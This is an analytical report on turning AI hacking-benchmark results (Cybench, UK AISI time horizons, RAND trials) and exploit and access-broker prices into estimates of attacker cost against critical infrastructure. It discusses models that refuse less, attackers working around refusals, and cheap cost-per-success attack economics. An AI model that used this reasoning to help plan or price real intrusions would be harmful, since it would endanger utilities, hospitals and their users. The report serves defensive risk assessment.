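# Using AI cyber-capability benchmarks to estimate attacker cost for critical infrastructure

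## What do AI hacking benchmarks measure, and what does an attacker pay for?

An AI cyber-capability benchmark is a fixed set of hacking tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. AI companies, government institutes and universities run these tests because systems that can write software can often break into it too. They usually report a success rate, which is the share of tasks or attempts that a system completes under stated limits. People who defend power grids, hospitals and banks need a different measure, attacker cost, which is everything an attacker spends or risks to reach a goal: labour, computing, purchased access and tools, infrastructure, elapsed time, and the chance of getting caught. When that cost falls, more people can carry out attacks, and those who already could can carry out more of them.

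Success rates do not convert easily into costs. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of the tasks in a widely used benchmark called Cybench, with spending on the model capped at $2.10 per attempt. The operator of a regional power grid can learn from this that a cheap AI system solves most of a set of puzzles that once challenged professional hackers, but not whether an attacker now needs less money, fewer people or less time to black out her region than a year ago. David Slater, co-founder of the security-testing company Armadin, complained in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that current tests cover "the most bare bones fundamentals of capabilities". He wants new ones to measure how much effort or money a longer attack takes. Slater sells security testing, so he has an interest in saying this, but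 the complaint is fair.

### Models, agents and flaws

A language model only produces text. To make it attack anything, researchers wrap it in a scaffold, which is software that repeatedly runs the model's output as commands on a computer and returns the results to the model. The model and scaffold together make an agent. In each round of *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), the agent proposes an action, the test environment executes it, and the agent adds the result to its memory. The original *Cybench* agent kept only its instructions and the last three rounds in memory, and it had to stop after 15 rounds.

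The choice of scaffold changes the score. When Zhang and colleagues replaced one-off commands with a live terminal, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from solving 17.5% of the 40 tasks to 20%, while OpenAI's GPT-4o dropped from 17.5% to 10%. That is a gain of one task and a loss of three, too few to rely on the exact figures. Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) reported in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* that the pairing of model and scaffold changed results by a factor of up to 2.6 in contests where agents attack and defend at the same time. An attacker with a better scaffold than the testers may therefore get more out of the same model than its published score suggests.

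Benchmark scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collects about fifteen cyber benchmarks, which count successes quite differently. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports average success on single attempts. OpenAI counts a scenario in its simulated networks as passed if any of 16 attempts succeeds. An attacker who copied OpenAI's method would also have to pay for the failed attempts.

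A vulnerability is a weakness in software, and an exploit is the input or program that uses the weakness to do something the owner never authorised. An attacker needs both, and a model may be much better at finding vulnerabilities than at building exploits, or the reverse. Epoch AI judged in June 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch's index of cyber benchmarks, which mostly measure exploit-building. The model's effect on finding vulnerabilities was much harder to judge. Reports of serious vulnerabilities jumped after its release, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in model credits to the search, so the increase may simply have come from more spending.

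The attacker's cost also depends on whether the flaw is new. If the software's maker does not yet know about it, no fix exists, but the attacker, or whoever sold it to him, had to find it. A published flaw is listed in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so the attacker can skip the search, but he can only reach systems whose owners have not installed the fix. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, notes that unskilled attackers used to need code from better programmers to use known flaws. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, now writes and runs such code on request.

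Critical infrastructure runs on both information technology (IT), which handles email, records and billing, and operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical processes, such as the breakers in a substation or the pumps in a waterworks. An attacker can steal a utility's customer records without touching OT, but stopping its turbines usually requires reaching OT or disrupting the IT it depends on. Most of the benchmarks that Epoch AI collected test ordinary software such as web applications, browsers and operating systems, which gives a grid operator reason to be cautious about applying the results to OT.

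### Three kinds of test

Capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs) are the least realistic of the practical tests. Each is a security puzzle in which the solver must find a hidden string, the flag, on a deliberately vulnerable system. Human hackers have long trained and competed on them. CTFs are cheap to run, and they are easy to score because the agent either produces the flag or doesn't.

Tests built from flaws that programmers left in real software are closer to practice. They demand different things of the agent, and a cost estimate can go wrong if it treats them alike. CyberGym contains 1,507 historical flaws. For each, the agent reads a description and must make the program crash, which is far short of breaking in. In ExploitGym, which has 898 flaws, the agent must run its own code on the target, but with the standard protections switched off. ExploitBench keeps the protections on and gives partial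 credit on a ladder of 16 capabilities, but it uses only 41 flaws, all from one browser component. CVE-Bench has 40 web applications with known flaws. OpenAI runs 34 of them and withholds the flaw's description and the source code, so its agents have to find the flaw before they can exploit it.

Cyber ranges are the benchmarks that most closely resemble a whole attack. A range is a simulated network of several machines where an agent must complete a chain of steps to reach an objective. The UK AI Security Institute scores its ranges by the average number of steps an agent completes out of the total. Its agents start with access to the network, so the scores don't account for what an attacker would spend to get that access.

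Multiple-choice tests of security knowledge are of little use for estimating attacker cost, because a model that knows how an attack works may not be able to carry it out. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues found that 2025 models scored around 70% on knowledge questions but only 20 to 40% in multi-step contests against opponents. Newer models will have different scores on both.

### Cybench, and what its difficulty scale means

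AI companies have used Cybench widely, and its design is public. Zhang and colleagues took its 40 tasks from four professional-level competitions held between 2022 and 2024: 17 from HackTheBox, 12 from SekaiCTF, 9 from GlacierCTF and 2 from HKCert. The tasks cover six fields, including cryptography, web security and the analysis of compiled programs. Later users run slightly smaller versions. Kassianik and colleagues, for example, used 39 tasks, allowed the agent up to three answers per task, and averaged over three runs.

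In one task, the agent faces a website whose login page asks for a one-time password, and it gets a copy of the site's code. The code reveals a username and password and contains a bug in the one-time password check. The copy holds only a dummy flag, so the agent has to use both weaknesses against the running site to get the real one. It scores 1 if it gets the real flag and 0 otherwise.

Zhang and colleagues also broke tasks into subtasks, which are questions that guide the solver along the route ("which file contains the account credentials?"). This allows partial credit and makes it easier to see where an agent gets stuck. But guided scores depend on someone already knowing the route. On a real target, the attacker must pay an expert for that knowledge, so estimates of attacker cost should start from unguided scores.

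Cybench has an unusually concrete measure of difficulty called First Solve Time, which is how long the fastest human team in the competition took to solve a task. It ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. In 2024 it predicted AI agents' success well. The agents solved 73% of the tasks with a First Solve Time of up to 11 minutes at least once, and without guidance they solved none that had taken humans longer. By June 2026, Epoch AI had written that Mythos Preview essentially saturates the benchmark, meaning that it scores about as high as the test allows.

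First Solve Time ranks tasks by difficulty, but a time of 11 minutes doesn't mean that an agent saves 11 minutes of wages. It records the fastest team, and the HackTheBox competition had 4,493 teams, so it is no guide to the hours an ordinary professional would need. A team may also have several members, so 11 minutes on the clock can be an hour of paid work. The competitions differ from one another too, and Zhang and colleagues hesitate to compare times across them. To convert First Solve Time into a labour cost, one would need to know who was in the team and how long each of them worked.

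When most strong models solve nearly every task in a benchmark, it can no longer rank them by skill, but it can still rank them by cost. Some newer benchmarks, such as Vals AI's *CyberBench v1.1* (2026), report cost alongside accuracy. CyberBench covers finding and patching bugs, and also lists duration and tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for).

### The stages of an intrusion

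The usual yardstick for how much of a real attack these benchmarks cover is ATT&CK. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018), in *MITRE ATT&CK*, describe it as a knowledge base of attackers' tactics and techniques built on real-world observations. MITRE is an American non-profit research organisation. In ATT&CK, a tactic is the reason for an action. The list of tactics also serves as a list of stages, though attackers may skip some and return to others.

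MITRE currently lists 15 stages of an attack on an ordinary IT network. The attacker first gathers information about the target (reconnaissance) and acquires what the attack will need (resource development). The attacker then gets into the network (initial access), runs malicious code (execution), keeps the foothold (persistence) and gains wider permissions (privilege escalation). Stealth and defense impairment keep defenders from seeing or stopping the intruder. Credential access, discovery and lateral movement take the intruder from one machine to the next. The attacker also gathers data (collection), steers the compromised machines (command and control) and carries the data away (exfiltration). In the last stage, impact, the attacker manipulates, interrupts or destroys something. Older studies count 14 stages because MITRE did not split "defense evasion" in two until April 2026, according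 to its *Updates* (2026) for that month.

Industrial systems have their own 12-stage list. Most of the names are the same, but the list has no exfiltration stage, and MITRE adds two stages that have no counterpart in an office. "Inhibit response function" means stopping safety systems and operators from reacting to a dangerous state, and "impair process control" means manipulating or damaging the physical process. According to *Threat-based Security Controls to Protect Industrial Control Systems* (2025), this list concentrates on the lowest levels of an industrial network, closest to the machinery. *The MITRE matrix*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, points out that control systems also rely on IT, so the techniques on the ordinary list cannot be ignored. An attacker who starts from a utility's office network and aims at its turbines may have to pay for stages on both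 lists.

A CTF covers very little of these lists. The agent in the login task received the address and the code, so it had no reconnaissance to do. It also did not have to hide, keep its access or move to other systems afterwards. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) criticize existing benchmarks for leaving out critical steps such as chaining exploits and command and control. This is true of the benchmarks in their table, which includes no cyber range, but not of all benchmarks, because ranges test whether an agent can link steps. A typical range still leaves out resource development, the stage at which a real attacker does much of his buying.

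### What the attacker pays for

The table sets the parts of attacker cost beside what a benchmark can contribute to estimating each.

| Part of the cost | What it covers | What a benchmark can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Model use, and the machines on which the agent runs | Direct measurement of model use, for the tested task |
| Labour | People who plan, attack and supervise | Partial: which tasks an agent completes without an expert |
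| Elapsed time | Hours or months from first step to goal | Partial: running time of the tested task |
| Purchased access and tools | Stolen logins, ready-made exploits | Indirect: whether an agent can produce a substitute |
| Infrastructure | Servers, domains, accounts | Nothing |
| Exposure | The chance of detection, arrest or retaliation | Almost nothing, as most tests have no active defenders |

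Computing is the easy cost to estimate, but even its published dollar figures are narrow. Kassianik and colleagues' figures for Cybench cover model tokens but leave out the machines that hosted the tests and the time people spent reviewing results. Their scores also depend on both a model's ability and how often it refuses. Claude Fable 5 scored 0% because it refused all 117 attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4% after refusing 106 of 117. Those two scores are of little use for estimating what an attack would cost. An attacker whose model refuses will try another, so the relevant score is that of the best model that will do the work. DeepSeek v4 Flash refused nothing and solved 86.4% of the tasks under the same spending cap.

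The best evidence on labour comes from the RAND study. Sperisen and colleagues first gave people eight hours and the chatbots available in August 2025, and even participants with some security background almost never solved the harder CTFs. In 2026 the researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code. It solved each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with plain instructions and a person on hand mainly to deal with stuck processes. For this kind of task, then, an attacker no longer has to pay an expert, only a part-time supervisor. The study did not test choosing a victim, collecting a ransom or avoiding prison, which still require people.

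An attacker incurs some of these costs once and others with every attempt. Zhuo and colleagues observe that building an exploit costs about the same however many people use the vulnerable software, so attackers used to favour widely deployed systems, where the return justified the cost. If agents make that work cheap, obscure systems become worth attacking. And if each attempt is nearly free, a low success rate can still be profitable. This argument is sound for the attacker they have in mind, a criminal who wants the most money from a large pool of victims and does not care which of them pay. It applies poorly to an attacker who wants to disable one particular grid, because he cannot spread his failures over thousands of targets and each failure may alert that grid's defenders.

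Attacker cost is also separate from the damage to the victim. Anthropic's SCONE-Bench has agents attack copies of 405 smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency), and its main measure is the simulated money stolen. That figure is both the thief's takings and the owner's loss, but it doesn't measure what the theft cost to carry out. In other sectors, the attacker's takings also differ from the victim's loss. A criminal who locks a hospital's records hopes for a ransom, while the hospital loses days of treatment whether or not it pays. A saboteur who cuts a city's power may earn nothing. A fall in attacker cost makes such attacks affordable to more people, but the size of the loss depends on the victim's backups, its spare equipment, and how long it can operate manually.

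## What does the same work cost when people do it?

To judge whether AI makes attacks cheaper, we need to know what they cost without it. Attackers do not publish what they spend, so researchers estimate the human baseline indirectly. They ask experts what whole operations require, look up the prices of exploits and stolen access, and time skilled people on the tasks they set for AI agents. RAND has also run a randomised trial comparing people with and without AI.

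### Five sizes of operation

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, RAND, 2024) defines a scale of attackers' operational capacity (OC) that runs from a hobbyist to a superpower. RAND developed the scale to work out how well AI companies must protect their models from theft. The definitions describe the attacker's means and contain little about the target, so an analyst can also apply them to an attack on a hospital or a power grid.

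| Level | People | Time | Budget | What they start with | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies |
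| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover | Many leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of what is public | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades | The top priorities of the most capable states |

An operation belongs to a level if it is about as capable as the team described in that row, or less capable. OC3 also includes insiders, such as a disgruntled senior employee, who have far less money and skill than a criminal gang but already have access. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the scale unchanged, so the budgets still date from 2024, before AI agents could do much of this work.

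If a skilled attacker's time is worth $100 an hour, the OC2 and OC4 budgets are too small to be the full cost of the operations. A working year of 2,000 hours costs $200,000, so 100 people for a year cost $20 million, twice the OC4 budget. One person working for four weeks costs $16,000, which is also more than the OC2 budget. Either these attackers earn much less than $100 an hour or the budgets leave out wages, and it is unclear from the definitions which is true. It is therefore best to list people, time and money separately.

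Used that way, the scale makes claims about AI specific. If one person with $10,000 and an agent can now do what used to take ten professionals and $1 million, AI has moved an OC3 operation down to OC2. But the steps are so large that halving a ten-person gang's work with an agent would save hundreds of thousands of dollars in labour and still leave the gang in OC3.

The human cost baseline is least certain for the most capable attackers. Nevo and colleagues found that experts agreed much more about what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do than about OC4 and OC5. They also warn against pricing a state's attack by adding up the costs of its parts. For example, an analyst might estimate that it costs $500,000 to buy or develop an exploit that runs an attacker's code through Google's Chrome browser. But a state that already maintains such exploits can reuse them, so one more attack adds far less than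 the full cost of building the capability. The US Department of Defense alone allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020. For an attacker with that budget, an AI agent that saves a few weeks of work hardly changes the cost of a single operation, though it may let the same staff run more operations.

Some attacks were cheap long before AI. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts to rate ways of stealing an AI company's secrets, and the experts considered several of them feasible even for OC1 attackers, the lowest level on the scale. These included using exposed passwords, exploiting badly configured systems and tricking employees. Such attacks rely on the defender's mistakes and take little technical skill. The experts were rating attacks on AI companies, but a water utility can leave a remote login exposed just as easily. Attacking that utility already costs a person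 little, so AI cannot lower the cost by much, though it could help the attacker find more utilities with the same fault.

### What exploits and stolen access sell for

Few market prices for exploits record an actual sale, so they may not be firmer evidence than expert judgement. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) ranks published prices by the quality of the evidence. One of the better documented is the $900,000 that the security company Azimuth received in 2016 for getting into the San Bernardino attacker's iPhone, a sale the Washington Post reported in 2021. The $20 million advertised by the Russian broker Operation Zero is only an offer, as is a $30,000 listing from a seller of an exploit against FortiOS, the software on Fortinet's firewalls.

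The best-known offers are for zero-days (flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about) or exploits for them. In 2019, Crowdfense, a broker based in the United Arab Emirates, offered $3 million for an iPhone or Android exploit. According to 9to5Mac, its 2024 list offered $5 to $7 million for iPhone exploits, up to $5 million for Android and up to $3 million for Chrome. ForkLog found that the iPhone and Android maximums were unchanged in 2026. The Chrome maximum is six times the $500,000 in RAND's 2024 example, although a broker's maximum may be for a more complete or more reliable exploit.

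The offers rose while AI was getting better at hacking. Red Hot Cyber attributes the rise to growing demand and to devices that have become harder to break into. The rise doesn't show that AI has had no effect on the cost of making exploits, because brokers may be slow to update their public lists. According to SecurityWeek, Operation Zero's chief executive, Sergey Zelenyuk, told TechCrunch that two rivals with lower listed offers, Crowdfense and Zerodium, were probably offering more than their outdated lists showed. He was defending his own prices, but a list that stays the same for two years can't reliably show a recent fall in production costs anyway.

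A price also includes much more than labour. At $100 an hour, $900,000 would pay for 9,000 hours, or four and a half years of one person's work, but the buyer was also paying for scarcity, urgency and the seller's earlier failures. Secrecy raises the price too. ForkLog notes that Google's record payment to researchers who report flaws was $605,000, in 2022, for an Android exploit that chained five bugs. Crowdfense offers up to eight times as much for an Android exploit, partly because it does not tell Google, so the flaw stays open. The difference between the two sums is therefore a poor guide to how long the exploit took to build.

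Phone exploit prices are a poor guide to the cost of attacking a utility. An attacker who wants to enter a utility's network is more likely to need a flaw in an edge device, such as a firewall or remote-access gateway, which sits between the network and the internet. TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* examined historical prices from Nvwa, a defunct Chinese exploit-buying project, and found that flaws in edge devices were significantly cheaper than exploits for users' devices. The $30,000 FortiOS listing fits that pattern. TrendAI sells protection against such attacks and the Nvwa prices are old, so they are better evidence that edge-device flaws are cheaper than of what any exploit costs now.

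An attacker often does not need an exploit, because he can buy access to a victim from criminals called initial access brokers. The average price of that access fell by 69%, from $1,427 at the start of 2023 to $439 at the start of 2026, according to figures from the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis in Invezz's *Ransomware attacks soar as hackers pivot to small businesses* (2026). Even an OC1 attacker, with a budget of $1,000, could pay the average 2026 price and have more than half of his money left.

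Access bought for $439 may not be worth much. The Record traces the price data to Darkweb IQ, a cybercrime-prevention firm, which describes an "oversupply of cheap but operationally constrained inventory". Access to large organisations costs far more. Rapid7, a security company, looked at six months of listings on five criminal forums and found an average starting price of $113,275. The victims' average revenue was $3.242 billion according to the sellers, who may have got it wrong. A few very expensive listings can also raise the average price. Still, a buyer who wants access to one particular large utility should expect a price closer to Rapid7's average, and can buy only if someone is selling that access. A purchase at $113,275 would cost about eleven times an OC2 budget, but only about a ninth of an OC3 budget.

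AI probably doesn't account for most of the fall in access prices. SANS, a security-training organisation, gives an average of about $671 for 2025, so more than three quarters of the fall since 2023 had happened before the agents that RAND found so capable in 2026. Chainalysis cites AI as one reason why access has become easier to produce in bulk, but it also cites infostealers, malicious programs that collect saved passwords from infected computers. Attributing the whole fall from 2023 to 2026 to AI would overstate how much AI had improved, because part of the fall came from a cheaper supply of stolen passwords.

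### How long the work takes a skilled person

Researchers time people doing the work to separate labour from scarcity and secrecy. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses such times to calculate a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes at a chosen success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) describes the procedure for its "narrow suite" of self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses. The suite has 95 tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

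AISI first estimates how long each task takes a human expert. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It then runs a model on the tasks, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, and records how often the model succeeds. Success tends to fall as tasks take humans longer. AISI uses that relationship to estimate the model's 80% time horizon, which is the length of the longest task the model would complete 80% of the time.

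The method comes from METR, a research non-profit that does the same for software engineering. The usual way to describe the falling success rate is a logistic curve. Let *t* be the time a task takes an expert, and let *h* be the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The chance of success is then

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *b* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting this chance to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of *h* × (1/4)^(1/*b*). If *b* were 1, a model with an 80% horizon of 16 minutes would have a 50% horizon of 64 minutes. The same model can look four times as capable if the reader overlooks the threshold.

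AISI estimates that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in the suite. The 16 minutes is the time experts take, not the time the model needs or the longest it can work unattended. Unlike First Solve Time in Cybench, the human times are meant to reflect how long an ordinary expert needs.

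The horizons have grown quickly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covered models released up to October 2025, used expert estimates of task times. It estimated that the best models' horizon at a 50% success rate rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling roughly every eight months. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any single model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. A horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second.

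Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then rose well above both trends, and AISI does not know whether they mark a new trend or a one-off jump. The suite has too few long tasks to settle this. Only six take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time under the cap, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. To estimate where a model's success falls to 80%, testers need tasks that it fails reasonably often, and these models hardly failed on the longest ones. Their horizons could therefore be slightly or much longer than the longest task. AISI also has only a few human timings for those six tasks, so their lengths are uncertain.

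The cap of 2.5 million tokens makes the comparison possible but also lowers the results. AISI says that without the cap, success rates are too high for it to calculate horizons. In its simulated networks, it allows up to 100 million tokens, 40 times as many, and expects that results would improve with still more. Attackers can also use more than 2.5 million tokens, so for cost estimates, AISI's horizons are more useful for measuring change between models than for estimating the most that a well-funded attacker could get from one.

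Human time is also an imperfect measure of how hard a task is for a model. Digital Watch reports that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level tasks on average, ahead of Mythos Preview at 68.6%, but both models did almost perfectly on the six longest tasks. If those six are among the expert-level ones, as their length suggests, the models failed on tasks that take people less time. AISI also says that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, while it easily completes others that people find hard. A cost model that bases success rates only on human hours will therefore get the rates for some steps of an attack badly wrong.

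An independent estimate is broadly consistent with AISI's. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, applied METR's method to hacking tasks with the help of ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the firm found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex reached a horizon of about three hours with two million tokens. In July 2026, AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open model that people can run on their own machines, performed about as well on 70 of its narrow tasks as these two models, which had come out four months earlier. An attacker who downloads a model does not depend on a company that may refuse his requests or close his account.

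### From 16 minutes to $27

A time horizon can be turned into money by multiplying it by a wage. At an assumed $100 an hour, a 16-minute task is worth

(16 / 60) × $100 = $26.67,

or about $27 of skilled labour. The wage is the weakest part of the calculation. At $30 an hour the same task is worth $8, and at $200 it is worth $53. Criminals in different countries earn very different sums, and people with the right skills may demand a premium for illegal work.

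The $27 is the value of the expert labour the task would take, not of the labour an attacker saves by using an agent. Suppose someone spends five minutes setting up the agent and checking its answer, and an expert takes over whenever the agent fails. With an 80% success rate, the expert is needed one time in five, at 16 minutes each, which averages 3.2 minutes per task. People then spend 8.2 minutes on each task, so the agent saves 7.8 minutes, or $13, before the cost of running the model. If setting up and checking took 13 minutes, using the agent would add 0.2 minutes of labour per task.

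A novice could not have done the task in 16 minutes, and perhaps not in 16 hours, so the agent gives him a result he would otherwise have had to hire someone to produce. The $27 is then a rough estimate of what he avoids paying, provided he could have found an expert willing to break the law for him. If he couldn't, AI has made possible an attack that he could not have carried out at any price, and an estimate based on saved wages leaves that out.

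*Elapsed time* is a third quantity. The agent might finish the 16-minute task in four minutes or take an hour unattended, but the labour value is $27 either way. Ten independent tasks of 16 minutes amount to 160 minutes of labour, worth $267, but ten agents running at once could finish them all in the time the slowest one takes. Speed matters when a defender is about to install a fix or has noticed the intruder, but it matters much less to a state that has given itself a year, as in OC4.

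Sperisen and colleagues' retest at RAND shows that even elapsed time is hard to measure cleanly. One model took advantage of progress that a different model had already made on the target. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that a system may be cheaper to attack a second time if its owner has not fully cleaned up after the first break-in. For cost estimates, this also means that a run on a previously attacked target can look faster and cheaper than one that starts from nothing.

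### What happened when RAND gave people AI

Wages and task times describe the work an agent could replace, but measuring what people gain from AI requires comparing people who have it with people who don't. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised controlled trial that AISI commissioned RAND to run. It took place from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 participants, some of them novices and others with a technical background. Half had access to AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half worked without AI.

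The participants attempted three end-to-end attack chains. The challenges covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. Taken at face value, these speedups would cut the labour per completed challenge by 55% for novices and 29% for technical participants.

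These results should not be taken at face value, because the speed differences and most of the completion differences were not statistically significant. If novices made up half of the participants, about 39 of them had AI and 39 did not. With groups of that size and completion rates near one half, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 22 points either way. An 18-point gain is therefore compatible with anything from no effect to a 40-point gain. The trial is weak evidence for or against the claim that AI helped novices.

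The speed figures also include only people who finished, which could understate how much AI helped. If AI helped some slower novices finish who would otherwise have given up, their times would raise the AI group's average time, while similar novices without AI would be left out of the comparison. Almost nobody finished the two harder chains, with or without AI, so the trial provides very little evidence about the work for which attackers would pay an expert most.

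The novices' uplift was strongest on the first questions in each chain, which helps to explain where the gain came from. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people basic skills, or the motivation to keep going, more than it sped up every step. If they are right, models of this kind of AI assistance should reduce the cost of getting started and leave the later steps nearly as expensive as before, instead of applying a constant discount to all of the attacker's labour.

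Refusals reduced the benefit further. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer, and 40% of those, or about one in five people in the AI group, needed three or more follow-up requests. A refusal delays an attacker even when he eventually gets around it, and the speeds measured in the trial already include that delay. An attacker whose model does not refuse would avoid it.

The trial's models were also old by the time the results came out in May 2026. Participants used them as chatbots and did the work themselves, whereas in Sperisen and colleagues' retest the agents did the work. The trial is therefore still a useful baseline for what people could do alone or with a 2025 chatbot, but its small measured uplift doesn't show how much an agent adds now. The retest, however, had no randomised comparison group of people using agents.

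Data from Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions and training, contradict the idea that novices gain most from working with AI agents. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes the company's three-day NeuroGrid competition, in which 120 teams used agents and 958 did not. Over the 36 challenges, experienced teams gained a good deal from agents, while less-skilled teams with agents did worse. But the competition cannot show that agents caused either result, because nobody assigned them at random. Weak teams may have turned to AI because they were struggling, and strong teams may have had better agents. RAND's trial avoided this problem by randomising, but it had too few people to detect any but a large effect.

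## How does a success rate become a cost per success?

An attacker who can try again pays for his failures as well as his successes. What matters to him is the cost per success, which is his total spending, failed attempts included, divided by the number of successes. Suppose each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened in earlier attempts. He pays *c* for the first attempt, and with probability 1 − *p* it fails and leaves him where he started. His expected cost *E* is therefore

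*E* = *c* + (1 − *p*) × *E*,

which gives *E* = *c*/*p*. At $1 an attempt and a 1% success rate, he should expect to spend $100.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, uses this measure in *When Success Rates Mislead* to argue that attacks with tiny success rates can still be affordable. In one of its challenges, which involved a misused cryptographic scheme, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 a run, or $224 per success. In another, which required moving between machines and exploiting an already published flaw, the model succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 a run, or about $965 per success. Both sums fit within the $1,000 budget of OC1, the lowest level on RAND's scale of attackers.

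These are averages, and any one attacker may spend more or less. At a 1.7% success rate, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding within 41 attempts, for about $156, and a one-in-twenty chance of still not having succeeded after 174 attempts and $660.

Success rates this low are also hard to measure precisely. One success in 24 runs would give Irregular's 4.16%. If that is what happened, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.1% to 21%, so the cost per success could be anywhere from $190 to $38,000.

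When a model never succeeds, *c*/*p* is undefined, but the testers' spending still gives a rough minimum for the cost per success. After *n* failures and no successes, the true success rate is probably below 3/*n*, so the cost per success is probably more than a third of everything the testers spent. Irregular contrasts a task that is still unsolved after $10,000 with one that testers abandoned after $2. By this rule, the first would probably cost an attacker more than $3,300. We know only that the second would probably cost more than 67 cents.

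### How a spending cap changes the cost

Testers have to stop a failing agent at some point, so they cap its steps, its tokens or its spending. With a spending cap *B*, the success rate *p*(*B*) and the average spending per attempt *c*(*B*) both depend on the cap, and the cost per success is *c*(*B*)/*p*(*B*). A higher cap gives slow attempts time to succeed, but it also makes hopeless attempts more expensive. The marginal cost of the successes gained by raising the cap from *B*₁ to *B*₂ is

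(*c*(*B*₂) − *c*(*B*₁)) / (*p*(*B*₂) − *p*(*B*₁)).

Irregular's second challenge shows how much a cap on spending per run can matter. Successful runs cost $7.15 on average, while the average for all runs was $40.18, because agents stopped when they succeeded and failing runs continued for up to 1,000 steps. If every success had cost exactly $7.15, capping each run at that amount would have preserved every success and cut the cost per success from $965 to at most $172. An attacker doesn't know the best cap in advance but can learn it from the first few successes.

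Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that Cybench scores rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. The study by Kassianik and colleagues also recorded the cost of running each model on the benchmark, which allows a marginal cost to be calculated. They ran each model three times on each of 39 tasks, for 117 attempts per model, and counted any attempt that exceeded its cap as a failure.

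The published cost of $1.16 per solve for GPT-5.5 is the run's total cost, $42.47, divided by 36.7, which is 94.1% of 39. But the $42.47 almost certainly paid for all 117 attempts, about 110 of which succeeded. If the totals covered only 39 attempts, Claude Opus 4.8's total of $94.58 would average $2.43 per attempt, which is above the $2.10 cap. Dividing total cost by the number of successful attempts gives about $0.39 per success for GPT-5.5. The other published figures need the same correction, so the comparison between models hardly changes.

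| Model | Cap per attempt | Success rate | Published cost per solve | Cost per successful attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $2.10 | 94.1% | $1.16 | $0.39 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $2.10 | 86.4% | $1.45 | $0.48 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $0.80 | 76.1% | $1.03 | $0.34 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $2.10 | 79.5% | $1.31 | $0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.10 | 76.2% | $3.18 | $1.06 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | $0.75 | 43.9% | $3.78 | $1.29 |

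The two DeepSeek v4 Flash rows come from a single run. Kassianik and colleagues replayed its records and counted an attempt as failed once its spending passed $0.80. The agents had no information about their budgets, so a real $0.80 cap would probably have produced similar results.

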